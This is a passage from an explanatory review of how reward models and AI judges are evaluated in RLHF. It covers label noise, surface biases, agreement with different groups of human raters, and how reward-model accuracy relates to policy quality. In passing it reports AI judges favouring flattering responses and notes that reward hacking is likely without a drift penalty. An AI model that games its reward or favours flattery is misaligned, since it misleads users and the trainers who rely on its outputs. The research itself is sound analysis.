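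The Bradley-Terry model predicts much of this effect, which Wu treats as damage that does not show up in accuracy. When a random fraction *e* of labels is wrong, the score gap for weak preferences is multiplied by about 1 − 2*e*, so it should halve at 25%, between Wu's two results. Halving every gap leaves the ranking of responses unchanged, and a developer can compensate by halving λ.

More worryingly, the reward model's scores depended more on response length as Wu swapped more labels. The correlation between score and length was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.39 with half of them swapped, at which point the labels contain no information about quality. Random errors can therefore bias the reward model. When there is little real signal to learn, surface features seem to account for more of the remaining variation in scores.

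Which pairs were mislabeled also mattered. Wu ran two more tests that each swapped 30% of the labels. Swapping labels on the clearest pairs left the signal largely intact, while swapping them on the closest pairs nearly destroyed it. The second test exaggerates the danger from a real judge, which would get about half of the very close pairs right instead of none. Still, the results suggest measuring agreement on close pairs, whereas Lee and colleagues' summarization figures leave out pairs on which the human annotator was unsure.

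Finally, Wu had each reward model choose the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts (best-of-N sampling), and scored the choices with the reward model trained on unswapped labels. This selection helped less as the share of swapped labels grew, and didn't help at all at 50%. Each reward model's own scores still rose with the number of responses, but adding responses can't lower the highest score, so the rise isn't evidence that the labels were good.

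### Surface features in real reward models

Reward models trained on ordinary preference data also learn systematic errors. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, as did four reward models trained on the same public preference dataset.

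On average, the features correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. The reward models contradicted the human majority in 39% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In pairs that tested jargon or vagueness, they contradicted it more than half the time. Some of this disagreement is unavoidable, because a majority of three people is a noisy standard when two responses have nearly the same content.

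These reward models favored lists much more strongly than the labels they learned from. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs where only one response used list formatting, that response won 65.5% of the time. On the test pairs, the reward models chose the list version 89.5% of the time. This can happen because, as in the two-judge example, a feature that earns any extra score decides every pair in which nothing else differs.

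Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. The judges preferred the more flattering response in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people preferred it in about half. A reward model trained on the judges' labels could therefore favor flattery more strongly than one trained on human labels. Yet this bias might barely lower overall agreement with people. If responses differ noticeably in flattery in only 5% of pairs, and the bias lowers the judge's agreement with people on those pairs by 30 percentage points, overall agreement drops by just 1.5 points.

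A high benchmark score does not rule out these errors either. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 benchmark. They padded correct answers to grade-school math problems from about 171 words to 477, then checked whether each model still preferred them to a wrong answer of ordinary length. An older DeBERTa model favored the padded answers, but several newer models sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Fein and colleagues think the newer models' developers overcorrected when they curated the training data to reduce length bias. When correct answers were worded with uncertainty, the five models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

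### Agreement with which humans

The same judge can agree much more closely with one group of people than with another. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared Qwen2.5 32B's ratings of the 1,600 summaries in the SummEval dataset with ratings by three experts and five crowdworkers. All of them rated the summaries on the same four qualities, such as coherence. Averaged over the four qualities, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'.

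Each crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation for their low agreement with the judge. Their shared preferences had little to do with which of 16 systems wrote the summary. The choice of system explained about 1% of the variation in the crowdworkers' average ratings, compared with 18% to 34% in the experts'. A weak judge isn't the explanation either, because the experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' no better than the judge's did. Judges from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters also agreed more with experts as they grew, but never with the crowdworkers.

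Both groups received the same instructions, but the experts rated the summaries twice and could see one another's first ratings before the second round. Narayanan could not separate the effect of expertise from that of this procedure. The study also covers only one dataset and one family of judges, and it compares ratings rather than preference labels. A gap this wide may be unusual, but 78% agreement is hard to interpret unless we know who supplied the human labels and how.

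Ordinary preference data has a milder version of this problem. When Wu asked 50 paid participants to compare responses from Anthropic's dialogues, their choices matched the dataset's labels only 56% of the time. Lee and colleagues' judge matched 69% of the helpfulness labels and 72% of the harmlessness labels with its best prompts. The two studies used different pairs, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. A judge can apparently match one group's labels better than a new group of people does, but this doesn't mean its judgment is better.

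### From reward model accuracy to policy quality

When a reward model's errors are random, its accuracy ought to predict how much it can improve a policy. Suppose its score for a response is the true quality plus unrelated noise, and both follow normal distributions. If the reward model's scores have a correlation of ρ with true quality, choosing the highest-scoring of several responses achieves a share ρ of the improvement that perfect scores would. Accuracy depends on the same correlation:

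$$\text{accuracy} = \frac12 + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}, \qquad \rho = \sin\!\bigl(\pi(\text{accuracy} - \tfrac12)\bigr)$$

| Reward model accuracy | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|
| 60% | 31% |
| 70% | 59% |
| 80% | 81% |
| 90% | 95% |

By this calculation, accuracy matters a lot, especially when it is low. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, analyzed the same model of random noise and then tested the link between accuracy and policy improvement in practice. They trained ten reward models on one dataset, flipping a different share of the labels at random for each. They then treated each reward model in turn as the "truth" and measured how accurately the other nine reproduced its preferences and how much of the possible improvement was achieved by policies trained with those nine.

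The rank correlation between accuracy and policy quality was 0.75 with best-of-N sampling and 0.61 with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Reward models with similar accuracy sometimes led to quite different policies. In some cases, the true score fell as the selection became stricter, which unrelated noise alone can't cause. These results come from favorable conditions, because the researchers introduced only random errors. With systematic errors, which differ from judge to judge, the link could easily be weaker. (The PPO runs had no penalty for drift, however, which makes reward hacking more likely.)

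*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found a similar contrast between the two methods across a wider range of reward models. The researchers first used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses to prompts from seven benchmarks. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses. They then trained policies with PPO against 17 of the reward models. Those with very low RewardBench 2 scores produced worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality.

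Some high-scoring reward models produced poor policies when the developer had built them from a different starting model than the policy or trained them on different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself. Melikidze and colleagues' high-scoring Skywork labeler also led to worse policies.

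### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, but reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the difference. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied reward variance, which is how widely scores vary among responses the policy is likely to write. If a reward model scores three such responses 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, it may rank them perfectly, but training will move the policy only slightly toward the best one.

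The researchers proved that the time needed to improve the policy by a given amount is at least proportional to the reward variance raised to the power −1/3. A thousandfold drop in variance therefore multiplies this minimum time by ten. This variance also depends on the policy, so a reward model that works well for one policy may barely distinguish the responses of another.

To test this, they trained reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and other models' responses. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by taking an existing reward model's scores, which they treated as the truth, and shrinking the differences between them. They put all the reward models on the same overall scale, so the low variance did not simply reflect different units.

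| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfect ranking improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models. After one pass through the prompts, the improvement in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The negative correlation is partly due to the artificial reward model, so it doesn't show that accuracy is harmful. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94. Accuracy also matters more as training continues, because policies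 trained against inaccurate reward models stop improving sooner and may get worse.

Reward variance might also explain the reversal in Lee and colleagues' experiment. The rationales probably made the detailed prompt's labels more extreme and widened the score gaps, so the policy could improve more even though its reward model ranked slightly fewer pairs correctly. This is a guess, because Lee and colleagues do not report how widely the scores varied.

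GPT-OSS-20B's ratings in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* showed a similar mismatch between accuracy and policy quality, with direct judge reward.

### The case for agreement as a first check

The best evidence for checking agreement comes from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), which used nine reward models as labelers. Each model scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. The researchers turned each model's scores into a set of preference pairs and trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each set with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then compared the resulting policies without knowing which was which, casting 12,190 votes.

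The researchers had also measured how often each reward model matched human votes on about 16,000 earlier pairs. Of all the measures they tried, including accuracy on questions with verifiable answers, this agreement best predicted which policies people preferred, with a correlation of 0.77. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with policy quality among these nine models, all of which were already strong. The choice of labeler mattered, since four of the nine policies scored slightly lower than the model they started from.

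The correlation of 0.77 comes from only nine reward models, so the true value could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95, and choosing the best of many measures tends to inflate the observed correlation. The earlier pairs and the final votes also came from the same website. If its visitors like a certain style, a labeler that favors that style will often agree with them and will also produce a popular policy. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes this as a general weakness of judging reward models by human approval, because failures in training and evaluation then tend to coincide. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the votes for style, the correlation fell slightly.

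A reward model's performance on its weakest categories of prompts predicted policy quality better than its average performance did, raising the correlation to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area. This finding and the uneven labels in the Tencent experiment both suggest reporting a judge's agreement with humans separately for categories such as math, coding and open questions.

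Agreement with humans is most informative when the differences are large. If a judge's agreement on some task is near 50%, its labels are almost useless for training a reward model on that task, and a developer can discover this from a few hundred human-labeled pairs without training one. The 15-point gap in agreement between the largest and smallest PaLM 2 judges was accompanied by a gap in reward model accuracy. Gaps of one or two points between prompts are a much less reliable guide and are hard to measure. If a judge's verdicts under two prompts differ on 10% of pairs, detecting a two-point difference in agreement at two standard errors takes about 1,000 human-labeled pairs, and detecting a one-point difference takes about 4,000.
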